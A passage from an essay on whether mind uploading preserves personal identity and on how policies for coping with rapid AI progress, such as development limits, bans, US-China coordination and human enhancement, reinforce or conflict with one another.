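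One answer is that a person survives as whatever most closely continues them. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave no longer existed. This fits many people's intuitions, but it makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to a different body. Psychological theories, which base survival on continuing memories and mental states, are more favorable to the idea that a person survives uploading than biological theories, which require the brain or organism to survive. Chalmers leans towards the psychological view but would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading.

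The dispute affects which of the four options people would actually be choosing. If the pessimists about identity are right, a society that destructively uploaded everyone would have chosen extinction and left copies behind, while believing it had chosen integration. Gradual replacement is safer because it never leaves an original alongside the copy, but it would not reassure someone who believes that a person is a living organism.

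### What can people combine?

Several of the proposals work better together. Suppose a country needs five years to respond to a change and normally has twenty. If technology moves ten times as fast, the country has only two years and must respond more than 2.5 times as quickly. If limits on AI halved that pace, it would have four years and would need to respond only 1.25 times as quickly. If defences also lengthened the normal twenty years to thirty, it would have six years and could cope at its old speed.

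In other combinations, the measures conflict. Sanders and Casar's definition is so broad that their ban might remove AI tools that could help people find security flaws or reach agreement. A ban limited to systems well above the human level would keep those tools available but let development continue closer to the danger. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips, but China may see little reason to accept limits from a country trying to keep it behind. Slower growth would also leave governments with less tax revenue for social insurance, though fewer people would need it if jobs disappeared more slowly.

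The main conflict between amplifying human ability and limiting AI is over timing. Altman expects people to get smarter, and OpenAI would let AI become more capable as they do. The first permitted increase might be decades away if it had to wait for better-educated or genetically selected children to grow up. But if people's use of AI counted as part of their ability, each new model would raise the limit for the next.
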